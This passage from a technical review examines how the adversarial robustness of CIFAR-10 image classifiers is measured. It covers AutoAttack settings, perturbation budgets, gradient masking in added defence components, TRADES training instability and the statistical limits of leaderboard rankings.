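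Croce and Hein also ran nine evaluations of randomised defences, averaging gradients over 20 passes to counter the randomness. Accuracy was below the published figure in all nine, and more than 10 points below in seven.

### Loss, step size, restarts and targets

The first two rows of the table show that measured accuracy depends heavily on the loss that the attack maximises. Auto-PGD leaves both defences above their claimed accuracy when it uses cross-entropy, but removes more than 25 points when it uses the targeted DLR loss. The gap was larger still for a network from the same study that had no adversarial training, which scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under targeted DLR.

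Croce and Hein also compared attack settings across 43 models, using 100 steps and five restarts for each attack. Under ordinary PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the untargeted DLR loss. Under Auto-PGD, it was 54.00% and 48.53%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by four to five points, while adjusting the step size automatically lowered it by one or two.

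The average doesn't show that the best fixed step size varied from model to model. Of the three sizes tried, ε/4 was most often the best. A very large step of 2ε usually did badly, except on models with misleading gradients, where it amounted to a random search. A PGD column with one fixed step size can therefore test some models much more severely than others. Adding steps doesn't fix this, because the loss soon levels off.

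Restarts and targets also affect measured robustness. Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack with five restarts of an untargeted version, which accepts any wrong class. Outside MNIST, accuracy was lower under the targeted version in 35 of 36 cases. It fell from 46.03% to 44.28% on the original PGD-AT model, and from 48.41% to 35.93% on one other defence. Randomised models therefore face an easier test than deterministic ones in Ye and colleagues' "AA" column, although Croce and Hein also used untargeted losses on randomised models.

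### How many test images

Some published accuracies come from only part of the test set. If a model's true score on all $N$ test images is $p$, its score on a random subset of $n$ images has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

For a model with robust accuracy near 50% on CIFAR-10, the standard error from testing on a random subset instead of all 10,000 test images is 2.2 points with 500 images, 1.5 points with 1,000 and 0.17 points with 9,000. A baseline copied from a 1,000-image evaluation can easily be two points off from sampling error alone. If both models are tested on the same 1,000 images, part of the error cancels in the comparison, because images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

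Using subsets is reasonable because AutoAttack is slow. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating the top two models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard takes about 115 and 177 hours on a single older data-centre GPU.

### ε = 0.031 and ε = 8/255

The size of the allowed perturbation strongly affects the result. One randomised classifier in Croce and Hein's study scored 47.97% at ε = 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. Few authors would mix those two budgets by accident, but comparisons commonly mix 8/255 with 0.031 (about 7.9/255), the value in the original TRADES code. The smaller value reduces the allowed perturbation by 1.2%, which can only help the defence.

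Seven rows on RobustBench use 0.031:

- geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (59.64%)
- learnable boundary guided adversarial training, on two networks (53.57% and 52.86%)
- self-adaptive training (53.34%)
- TRADES (53.08%)
- a method that controls neural level sets (40.22%)
- k-Winners-Take-All (18.50%)

The TRADES row gives a rough estimate of the effect. Accuracy falls from 84.92% with no attack to 53.08% at 7.9/255, or about four points for each 1/255. If the decline is linear, increasing the attack strength from 7.9/255 to 8/255 would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points.

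Pang and colleagues provide a second estimate. They retrained and tested TRADES models in seven configurations at both budgets. Accuracy under AutoAttack was higher at 0.031 in six of the seven pairs. The differences ranged from −0.32 to +0.84 points, with a mean of +0.27. Each model was tested at the ε it was trained with, so the two models in a pair have different weights, and some of the difference between them is chance. The five-run averages for the WRN-34-10 are less affected by chance, at 54.28% for 0.031 and 53.94% for 8/255, a difference of 0.34 points.

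All three estimates suggest an effect of 0.3 or 0.4 points. That is too small to change the overall ranking much, but it is larger than the gaps between many neighbouring leaderboard rows. TRADES is 0.24 points above a method tested at the full 8/255, and the 53.57% entry is 0.06 points above the next row, which was also tested at 8/255. Attacking the released weights again at 8/255 would settle the order without retraining.

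### Where AutoAttack is too lenient

Using AutoAttack with the right ε on the full test set still doesn't guarantee a sound figure. MeanSparse, second on RobustBench, is a good example. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a network that has already had adversarial training and add an operator in front of each activation function. For every channel (one of the parallel feature maps inside a layer), they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values over the training set. The operator then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself:

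$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The operator is based on the idea that small variations around the mean carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. Adding it to the best model on the leaderboard raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and barely changed clean accuracy.

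The output is constant within the band around μ, so the gradient there is exactly zero. Amini and colleagues note that this would hinder training, so they add the operator afterwards. The zero gradient also hinders gradient attacks. An attacker can get around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real operator in the forward pass but substitutes a smoother function when computing gradients. With BPDA, Auto-PGD lowers the accuracy to 73.10%.

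Two other leaderboard entries that add a component to an existing robust model also lose several points under an adapted attack. One is MeanSparse on another network, and the other adds a neural-ODE block, a layer whose output is the solution of a differential equation, to one of Rebuffi and colleagues' models. A simpler attack succeeded against the neural-ODE entry. It created adversarial images on the original model, without the block, and then tried them on the full model.

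| Added component | Original model, AutoAttack (%) | With component, AutoAttack (%) | With component, adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural-ODE block on WRN-70-16 | 66.58 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Under the adapted attack, each of the three models scores lower than the network it was built on. The apparent gains of 1.57, 1.01 and 4.70 points become losses of 0.61, 2.13 and 2.38 points. On this evidence, none of the three components adds robustness, and they may well reduce it.

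What these cases have in common is gradient masking. A gradient attack can only follow the slope of the loss. If some part of the network makes that slope zero, erratic or random, the attack wanders or stops, even though adversarial examples are still there. Square Attack doesn't need gradients, but it is a much weaker attack on most networks, so it may not make up the difference. It isn't even hard to build a bad defence that passes. One could take a model that withstands Square Attack and FAB reasonably well and add a step that blocks gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) came close to doing this with a fully differentiable convolutional network placed in front of a classifier. The paper estimates that simple randomised ensembles of such models reach almost the best known AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with hardly any loss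 of clean accuracy. (RobustBench would reject these ensembles because they are random.)

Plain adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its structure, so it usually adds no new obstacle for an attacker. Strong attacks tend to give similar results on such models. Croce and colleagues point out that in a public contest to break Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. AutoAttack is therefore a reasonable common test for a table of training methods on standard networks. If a method also adds something that runs at test time, such as a filter, a special activation or a purification step, its row needs a result from an adaptive attack as well as the AutoAttack figure.

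Designing an adaptive attack usually takes an expert who understands the defence it targets. Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of this work in 2021 with a program that searches through combinations of known attack components. They tried it on 24 defences and report that it outperformed AutoAttack.

### The reliability flag and "Unknown"

RobustBench adds a warning flag to a model when Square Attack succeeds on images that the gradient attacks missed. K-Winners-Take-All and the neural-ODE model have this flag, but neither of the MeanSparse models does.

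A likely reason is that Square Attack is normally much weaker than the gradient attacks. Pan, Wu and colleagues ran the parts of AutoAttack separately on two WRN-28-10 models that showed no sign of gradient masking. Under Square Attack alone, the models kept 74.05% and 73.73% accuracy, over six points more than under the full ensemble. A defence could therefore weaken the gradient attacks by two or three points, which is about what MeanSparse does, and Square Attack might still find almost no adversarial examples that they missed. This makes the flag better at detecting severe masking than mild masking.

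The flag column is "Unknown" for 32 of the 99 rows. RobustBench doesn't define the term on the leaderboard, but every dated row with this label comes from ICLR 2021 or earlier. The most plausible explanation is that these evaluations predate the flag and nobody repeated them. If so, "Unknown" means that the check is missing and isn't evidence that the figure is wrong.

The separate results in Croce and Hein's study allow a similar check of the original PGD-AT and TRADES models, and both look normal. PGD-AT kept 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack alone, far above its 44.28% under targeted DLR. For TRADES, the figures were 59.43% and 53.10%. The order was reversed for k-Winners-Take-All, with 20.44% under Square Attack and 32.34% under targeted DLR.

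### TRADES runs that mask gradients

The released TRADES model looks sound, but a new training run of the same method may not be. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. They called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. The next table shows how many of ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1. The coefficient in the table is 1/λ in the TRADES loss.

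| Coefficient | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a coefficient of 3 and a batch size of 256, the unstable runs averaged 27.63% accuracy under PGD-10 and 12.92% under AutoAttack, while the stable runs averaged 24.40% and 20.09%. The unstable runs were also about one percentage point more accurate on clean images. A paper that reported only clean and PGD-10 accuracy would therefore make the unstable runs look better.

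Li and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty term of the TRADES loss. The penalty is meant to make the network stable, but the network can also lower it by making the loss surface so jagged that the training attack fails to find the bad perturbations. PGD-AT is probably less prone to this because it compares the network's prediction on the perturbed image with the correct label.

Several observations support this account. In the unstable run that they examined most closely, accuracy on attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on clean ones, which should be impossible for a working attack. At the batches where the trouble began, the gradient of the penalty term spiked while that of the ordinary loss stayed steady. They also tracked how well the attack converges, using a measure from earlier work:

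$$\text{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in S}\,\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\; \nabla_x \ell(x^k)\big\rangle$$

Here $x^k$ is the image after $k$ attack steps and $\ell$ is the attacker's loss. The formula uses the final gradient to estimate the most that the loss could still increase within the allowed set. This value is close to zero when the attack has converged, and it rose sharply in the unstable runs.

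Some of these runs recovered on their own after one bad batch changed the weights a lot, and Li and colleagues based a remedy on this recovery. When the measure exceeds a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. With this remedy, the same seeds averaged 24.50% under PGD-10 and 19.99% under AutoAttack, nearly the same as the stable runs.

The danger is much smaller in the most common setting, CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, where one run in six was unstable with a coefficient of 1 and none were with 3 or 6. Most of the experiments kept the learning rate constant, which few recipes do. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training on CIFAR-100, all three runs with a coefficient of 1 were still unstable, but none of the six with higher coefficients were.

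Gradient masking can distort a reproduced TRADES row. The baseline looks too strong if it is tested only with PGD, but under AutoAttack it looks too weak, and the new method's lead then appears several points too large. Choosing the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy worsens the distortion because masked checkpoints score higher on PGD-10. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 baseline of 40.32% used a coefficient of 1, the only value that produced masking on CIFAR-10. The low coefficient is enough to explain the low score, so there is no particular reason to suspect masking there, but a Square Attack result would rule it out. This check takes little compute and doesn't need the full AutoAttack. In one unstable run, accuracy was 12.15% under Square Attack alone and 28.72% under PGD-10.

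### One attack, many implementations

Even two columns that name the same attack may not be comparable, because the code can differ. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors. It ran every implementation on the same models, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

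They scored each attack over all perturbation sizes instead of one fixed ε. For each model they plotted robust accuracy against ε and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They then compared it with the area for the best result that any of the attacks found on each image:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

Here ρ is clean accuracy, $A$ is the area for the attack, $A^{*}$ is the area for all attacks combined, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the combination succeeds on every image. A score of 100% means the attack matched the combination at every budget, and 0% means it found no adversarial examples.

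For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD scored highest, with 97.6% and 97.5%. This supports AutoAttack's choice of components, and the fact that no single attack reached 100% supports combining them. But the version in ART, a widely used library, scored only 77.5% on the same test. Cinà and colleagues found that it starts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one, so it uses its allowed passes on restarts.

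On ImageNet, the original code for untargeted Auto-PGD scored 39.1% with its default cross-entropy loss, and another library's version scored 97% with the DLR loss. These scores cover every value of ε, so the 58-point gap can't be read as the difference in robust accuracy at 8/255. Still, "Auto-PGD" in a column heading doesn't identify the attack well enough without the library and the loss. Cinà and colleagues report crashes in three implementations, including one that fails on certain labels.

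### A cheaper attack than AutoAttack

Pan, Wu and colleagues tried to replace AutoAttack with a faster attack that uses constraint relaxation. An ordinary attack must keep the perturbation within ε at every step, so it can get stuck at a point where no small allowed move raises the loss. Their attack may exceed ε for a while but must then come back within it.

1. For ten steps, the perturbation may grow to 12/255.
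2. The limit returns to 8/255 for the next ten.
3. For one step, the limit drops to 4/255, which partly restarts the search.
4. The limit goes back to 8/255 for the remaining nine.

The next 30 steps repeat the pattern with half the relaxation and half the step size, and so on up to 150 steps. After each step, the attack trims a copy of the image to the real limit and checks whether that copy fools the model, so only adversarial examples within the limit count.

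Pan, Wu and colleagues tested a new attack on 105 models from RobustBench. It gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them and needed about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The difference in accuracy is small, with a median of about 0.1 percentage points among the 30 CIFAR-10 models with printed results. The top model's accuracy falls from 73.71% under AutoAttack to 73.59% under the new attack. The difference doesn't seem to be due to luck, though. On one model, the new attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed, and AutoAttack still failed on ten of them when the researchers reran it with 100 different seeds.

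Differences this small and uniform rarely change a ranking, but there are exceptions. An ensemble that uses adaptive smoothing drops from 68.06% to 67.35% and falls behind a WRN-28-10 that it had led by 0.33 points. The attack also doesn't overcome gradient masking. It leaves the second MeanSparse model at 71.85%, almost three points above the 68.94% that Auto-PGD reaches with BPDA. Pan, Wu and colleagues' table gives 72.08% as the best known accuracy for that model, so copying that figure overstates the model's robustness by more than three points.

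Neither this attack nor AttackBench has displaced AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues promised in the RobustBench paper to adopt any parameter-free attack that consistently beats AutoAttack on many models with a similar amount of computation. The constraint-relaxation attack appears to meet that condition, yet in April 2026 the leaderboard still used AutoAttack as its standard test and listed 73.71% as the best known accuracy of its top model. Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark also reports AutoAttack alongside PGD, and Ye and colleagues' table from November 2026 still has an "AA" column.

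## Random variation and differences too small to rank

Two models trained with the same recipe, architecture and data, and tested with the same attack, can still get different scores by chance. The 10,000 test images are a sample, and another 10,000 would give slightly different accuracies. Training depends on a random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images, so a second run with a new seed produces a different network. AutoAttack also makes random choices. For most CIFAR-10 models, the choice of test images and the seed each shift the score by a few tenths of a percentage point, while the attack's randomness changes the result on only an image or two.

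### The error from 10,000 test images

Under attack, a model either keeps the right label on an image or loses it, so each image scores 1 or 0. Suppose that the test images are a random sample from a large population of similar pictures, and that the model's accuracy on the whole population is $p$. Its score on $n$ images then has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this calculation for tests of language models, and it works the same way for images. With $p = 0.53$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the standard error is 0.50 points.

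If the errors of two models are unrelated, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.50^2} \approx 0.71$ points. A difference is statistically significant at the usual 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.4 points. Two equally robust models would differ by that much in only one comparison in twenty.

A claim that one training method is more robust than another is also about images outside the test set, so it is subject to sampling error even when everyone uses the same 10,000 images. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts ignoring this error only for people who care about those particular test items and no others.

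### Comparing models image by image

The shared test set does help in another way, because part of the sampling error cancels when both models face the same images. Let $b$ be the number of images that only model A gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only model B gets right. All other images add nothing to the difference, which is $(b-c)/n$. If $D = (b+c)/n$ is the share of images on which the models disagree, the standard error of a small difference is

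$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

If exactly one of two models, A and B, is correct on 600 of 10,000 test images (6%), the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is just under 0.25 percentage points. A lead of about 0.5 points is then statistically significant at the 95% confidence level, for example when only A is correct on 325 of those 600 images and only B is correct on the other 275.

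A disagreement rate of 6% is low for adversarially trained networks. Rebuffi and colleagues took three checkpoints from a single training run, and each pair disagreed on at least 17.8% of the test images. Networks from separate runs probably disagree on more.

| Share of images on which the models disagree | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest difference that passes the 95% level (points) |
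|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 17.8% | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 50% (unrelated errors at 53% accuracy) | 0.71 | 1.38 |

A paired test needs the outcome for every image, and a copied number doesn't include it. From the 53.08% for TRADES, a reader can work out that the model classified 5,308 images correctly under attack, but not which ones. Miller notes that scores reported separately can still be compared using the unpaired test. For robust accuracies near 53%, its threshold is 1.4 points. Researchers who attack released weights again can save the outcome for each image and use the paired test.

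An error bar beside each copied score would be of limited help in comparing methods. Wang points out that the error of a difference depends on which two models are compared, so no single error bar per model is right for every comparison.

### How much the training seed matters

The most thorough measurement of seed effects on CIFAR-10 used ordinary training, without adversarial attacks. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times for 64 epochs each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

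Jordan then split the test set into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The lucky runs had hardly learned anything more. They happened to get more of those particular images right. If a share $q_i$ of all runs gets image $i$ wrong, and errors on different images are independent, the standard deviation between runs should be

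$$\sigma_{\text{seed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}$$

This formula predicted 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

It also gives a rough estimate for adversarial training. Two runs disagree on image $i$ with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$, so $\sigma_{\text{seed}} = \sqrt{D/(2n)}$. A disagreement rate of $D = 17.8\%$ gives 0.30 points. The two sets of ten adversarial training runs by Gowal and colleagues had standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.39 points, so the estimate seems about right, even though the 17.8% comes from checkpoints of one run.

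When errors are independent in this way, the paired standard error for two single runs already includes the seed variation, so adding it would count it twice. Repeated runs on one test set, however, don't capture the sampling error, which is why Wang criticises studies that measure only the spread between runs. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, for example, PGD-AT with weight averaging scored 50.49% under AutoAttack and LIET, a faster method, scored 49.99%. Both figures are means of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. Accounting only for seed variation, the difference is between 0.16 and 0.84 points, so PGD-AT would probably stay ahead in more runs on the same images. These figures don't show whether it would stay ahead on new images.

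Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. In that benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, the lowest standard deviation under AutoAttack is 0.08 points, for both PGD-AT and a fast method called FGSM-PGI. If results are normally distributed, that figure is compatible with a true value from 0.04 to 0.50. Other small sets of runs had larger spreads. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, for attacks that change only a few pixels. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports 0.61 and 0.74 points for two methods over four runs.

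With only a few runs, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two methods perform equally. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), a study of image recognition without attacks, two variants differed by 0.10 points over three seeds, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to +0.82. The paper rightly does not call them equivalent.

Networks trained with different random seeds can have similar clean accuracy but differ in how robust they are. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST to nearly the same clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. The share of images on which they could prove the network robust had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least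 0.966, so the choice of test images doesn't explain the differences. The size of the effect shouldn't be applied to CIFAR-10 tables, because the networks had no adversarial training and 28.9 was the largest value among the perturbation budgets tested, at an ε where provable robustness was falling steeply.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Seeds matter far more for some fast methods. Pan and Yao trained each of these three methods three times on CIFAR-10, with one attack step per batch:

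| Method | How it tries to keep one-step training stable | Accuracy under AutoAttack, mean ± standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | Starts each attack from information saved earlier in training | 49.89 ± 0.08 |
| FGSM-RS | Starts each attack from a random point | 43.09 ± 5.33 |
| ELLE | Penalises curvature in the loss around each image | 32.46 ± 25.27 |

They attribute the two large spreads to catastrophic overfitting and sensitivity to the random start. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Robust overfitting lowers PGD-AT's accuracy by several points over many epochs, whereas in catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. *SORA* (2026) describes the drop as taking only a few epochs, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rises quickly.

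Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a training attack that covers too little of the threat model. Without a random start, FGSM changes a pixel value by the full ε or not at all. The network can learn to resist those changes and remain vulnerable to the smaller ones in between. In their experiments, a network trained this way had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. A random start raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, but doubling the step size to 16/255 returned it to 0.00%. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that a random start doesn't prevent the collapse when ε or the step size is large. For the network without a random start, stopping training before the collapse gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

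ELLE's average of 32.46% describes none of its three runs. No method in the benchmark averaged more than 50.5% under AutoAttack. If no single ELLE run scored much above that, the mean and standard deviation fit only one run at about 3% and two at about 47%. Assuming that the two good runs were also alike under PGD, and that the collapsed run was the weakest under every attack, the published figures give approximate values for all of them:

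| ELLE on CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published mean ± standard deviation | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 48.89 ± 5.98 | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 32.46 ± 25.27 |
| Two good runs (reconstructed) | 52.7 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 47 |
| Collapsed run (reconstructed) | 46.7 | 42.0 | 37.0 | 3 |

A paper based on one of these runs would have had a two-in-three chance of reporting about 47%, with no sign of a problem. Otherwise it would have reported 3% or, more likely, the researchers would have suspected a bug and trained again. If PGD-10 had been the only attack, even the collapsed run would have shown 47%. The failure looks more like gradient masking than the textbook collapse, in which PGD accuracy itself falls to zero. Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy, as the benchmark does, can't reliably screen it out.

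The FGSM-RS runs, by contrast, have nearly the same spread under PGD-10 (5.09 points) as under AutoAttack. One or more runs may have collapsed in the usual way, in which case the selection rule would have selected an earlier, weaker checkpoint.

A small spread can also occur when every run fails in the same way. Plain FGSM training without a random start has a standard deviation of only 0.30 points, but its robust accuracy is 37.28% and its clean accuracy is 69.17%. These results resemble those of the early-stopped network of Wong and colleagues, so all three runs probably collapsed and the selection rule picked an early checkpoint from before the collapse each time. Stability on one dataset also doesn't guarantee stability on another. ELLE's standard deviation was 0.21 points on Tiny ImageNet, while that of NuAT, a method that penalises inconsistent predictions, rose from 0.18 on CIFAR-10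 to 3.29 on CIFAR-100.

### Repeating AutoAttack

AutoAttack draws random starting points, and its Square Attack component also makes random changes to the image. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models. On a CIFAR-10 model with 62.82% robust accuracy, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.016 points, or fewer than two images. For the other three models, it was between 0.000 and 0.018 points. The sampling error for the CIFAR-10 model is about 0.48 points, 30 times its standard deviation across seeds.

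The software version can affect results more than the attack's seed does. Croce and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet model varied by up to 0.16 points across versions of PyTorch and torchvision, probably because the versions resize images slightly differently.

AutoAttack gives similar results with different seeds, so repeating it is a poor use of computing time for putting an error bar on a ranking. This agreement also isn't evidence that the measured accuracy is close to the true robust accuracy, because every repetition can miss the same adversarial examples.

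### RobustBench ranks 62 to 67

Six neighbouring entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard lie within 0.66 points of each other:

| Rank | Method | Network | ε | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | Hypersphere embedding | WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 53.74 |
| 63 | Learnable boundary guided training | WRN-34-20 | 0.031 | 53.57 |
| 64 | Training attacks stopped early | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 53.51 |
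| 65 | PGD-AT, training stopped early | WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 53.42 |
| 66 | Self-adaptive training | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 53.34 |
| 67 | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 53.08 |

A reader who has only these numbers can use only the unpaired test, and none of the fifteen pairs has a gap close to the 1.4-point threshold. The largest gap, between ranks 62 and 67, is less than one standard error, and the smallest, between ranks 63 and 64, is a difference of six images.

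Per-image outcomes would probably not separate the entries either. For the 0.66-point gap to pass a paired test, the two networks would have to disagree on fewer than about 11% of the images, and even checkpoints from a single run disagreed on more than that. If every pair disagreed on only 6%, two of the fifteen differences would pass, both against TRADES. But testing fifteen pairs makes it more likely that some difference passes by chance. The standard correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, would raise the threshold to 0.72 points, and no pair would pass.

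The order would mean little even with a much larger test set. Three of the entries faced the slightly smaller ε, which is worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, and three use a network twice as wide. The six are best read as tied. By contrast, the original PGD-AT model at 44.04% trails TRADES by nine points, or almost 13 unpaired standard errors, so chance in the test images can't explain that gap. (The training recipe can.)

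### The best of several runs

Everything so far assumes that no score was picked as the best of several runs. If researchers train a model five times and report the best result, the expected score is 1.16 standard deviations above the average run, and with ten runs it is 1.54 above. Given the seed spreads that Gowal and colleagues measured, reporting the best of five runs adds 0.27 to 0.45 points, and reporting the best of ten adds 0.35 to 0.60. A gain of 0.45 points would lift TRADES from rank 67 to rank 64.

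Picking the best of several trained networks makes sense for someone who needs only one, if its advantage carries over to new images. In Jordan's experiment almost none of the advantage did, and the run with the highest score on one half of the test set was no better than average on the other. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, scanned up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, and a search that large will always turn up an impressive score. Le and Cao found that lucky seeds kept their advantage on MNIST but much less reliably on Mars photographs, where the correlation between scores on the two halves fell as low as 0.31. They object that choosing the best seed amounts to tuning a setting on the test data. Even when a seed does give a better network, it doesn't make the training method better.

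Trying several variants of a method has the same effect. If a paper tests ten combinations of loss weight and augmentation on the test set and reports the best one in its main table, that score is partly due to luck, even when a few of the variants really are better. The baseline is usually run with one setting or its score is copied, so the bias favours the new method.

Selection can also favour a copied baseline if the released model was the best of several runs. Kanai and colleagues' reproduced AWP models scored 0.57 points lower on average than the released one. The best of about nine runs would be expected to beat the average by 0.57 points if the standard deviation across seeds were 0.39 points, as would the best of about twenty if it were 0.30 points. Selection could explain part of the gap, but unless the AWP developers trained the model many times, some other difference probably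 contributed.

The bias is largest when authors leave out failed runs. Without its collapsed run, ELLE would average about 47% under AutoAttack instead of 32.46%, and its standard deviation would no longer reflect the failure of one run in three.

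## Benchmarks that retrain every method under one recipe

Averaging several runs reduces only the effect of chance. To also remove differences in recipe, architecture, data and evaluation, researchers have to retrain every method under the same conditions. Pan and Yao did this in April 2026 for fast adversarial training, a family of methods designed to match the robustness of PGD-AT with far fewer attack steps.

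### The FastAT Benchmark

The benchmark has 21 rows for CIFAR-10, made up of 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD-AT. Pan and Yao reimplemented them all in one codebase. For each run, the program loads one configuration file that all methods share and a second one for the particular method. The shared conditions are:

- Network: a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the similar PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet.
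- Training: 100 epochs in batches of 128, with one learning-rate schedule, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, simple crops and flips, and label smoothing of 0.4.
- Data: only the original training images, with no outside or generated ones (Pan and Yao suspect that synthetic data inflates scores).
- Checkpoint: the one with the best PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-back images, or 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet.
- Evaluation: three lengths of PGD, AutoAttack and the constraint-relaxation attack, on three training runs per method. Training time and peak GPU memory appear beside the accuracies.

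When a benchmark retrains every method under one recipe, the gap between two methods' scores should come only from differences between the methods and random variation, provided that the implementations are correct and the recipe suits all methods equally well.

Pan and Yao also have a stake in the ranking because it includes four of their own earlier methods. LIET and the related FGSM-UAP, FGSM-CUAP and FGSM-FUAP all finish in the top seven on every dataset. These results aren't evidence of bias, but researchers know best how to implement and set up their own methods.

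### Results on CIFAR-10

These are nine of the 21 rows:

| Method | Approach | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | Several attack steps | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | Penalises changes in the outputs | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| LIET | Removes label information during training | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | Reuses information from earlier attacks | 79.72 | 49.89 | 2,647 |
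| GAT | Guided attack with an added penalty | 85.10 | 49.15 | 2,876 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | Random start, smoothed convergence | 80.54 | 48.64 | 1,824 |
| N-FGSM | Starts from stronger random noise | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| PGD-AT | Several attack steps | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| FGSM | One attack step | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 |

Timing every method in the same codebase lets readers compare speed as well as robustness. A method is worth considering if no other method is both faster and more robust, and five methods qualify on CIFAR-10. FGSM-RS-CS is the fastest of the five and PGD-AT with averaging is the most robust, with FGSM-UAP, LIET and NuAT in between. Memory use can also distinguish methods with similar accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI and LIET reach 19.55% and 19.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, but FGSM-PGI needs 18.57 GB of GPU memory and LIET needs 4.61 GB.

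GAT ranks eighth of 21 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, so Pan and Yao are wrong there when they describe it as having high clean accuracy but some of the lowest robust accuracies. Its robust accuracy is 0.84 points lower than LIET's and its clean accuracy is 4.42 points higher, a tradeoff many users would accept.

### PGD-AT with and without averaging

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass the robustness of PGD-AT with much less computation. Whether they surpass it depends on the PGD-AT baseline. FGSM-PGI scores 5.56 points higher than plain PGD-AT but 0.60 points lower than PGD-AT with weight averaging. Of the 19 fast methods, 15 score higher than plain PGD-AT (FreeAT by only 0.01 points), and none scores higher than PGD-AT with weight averaging.

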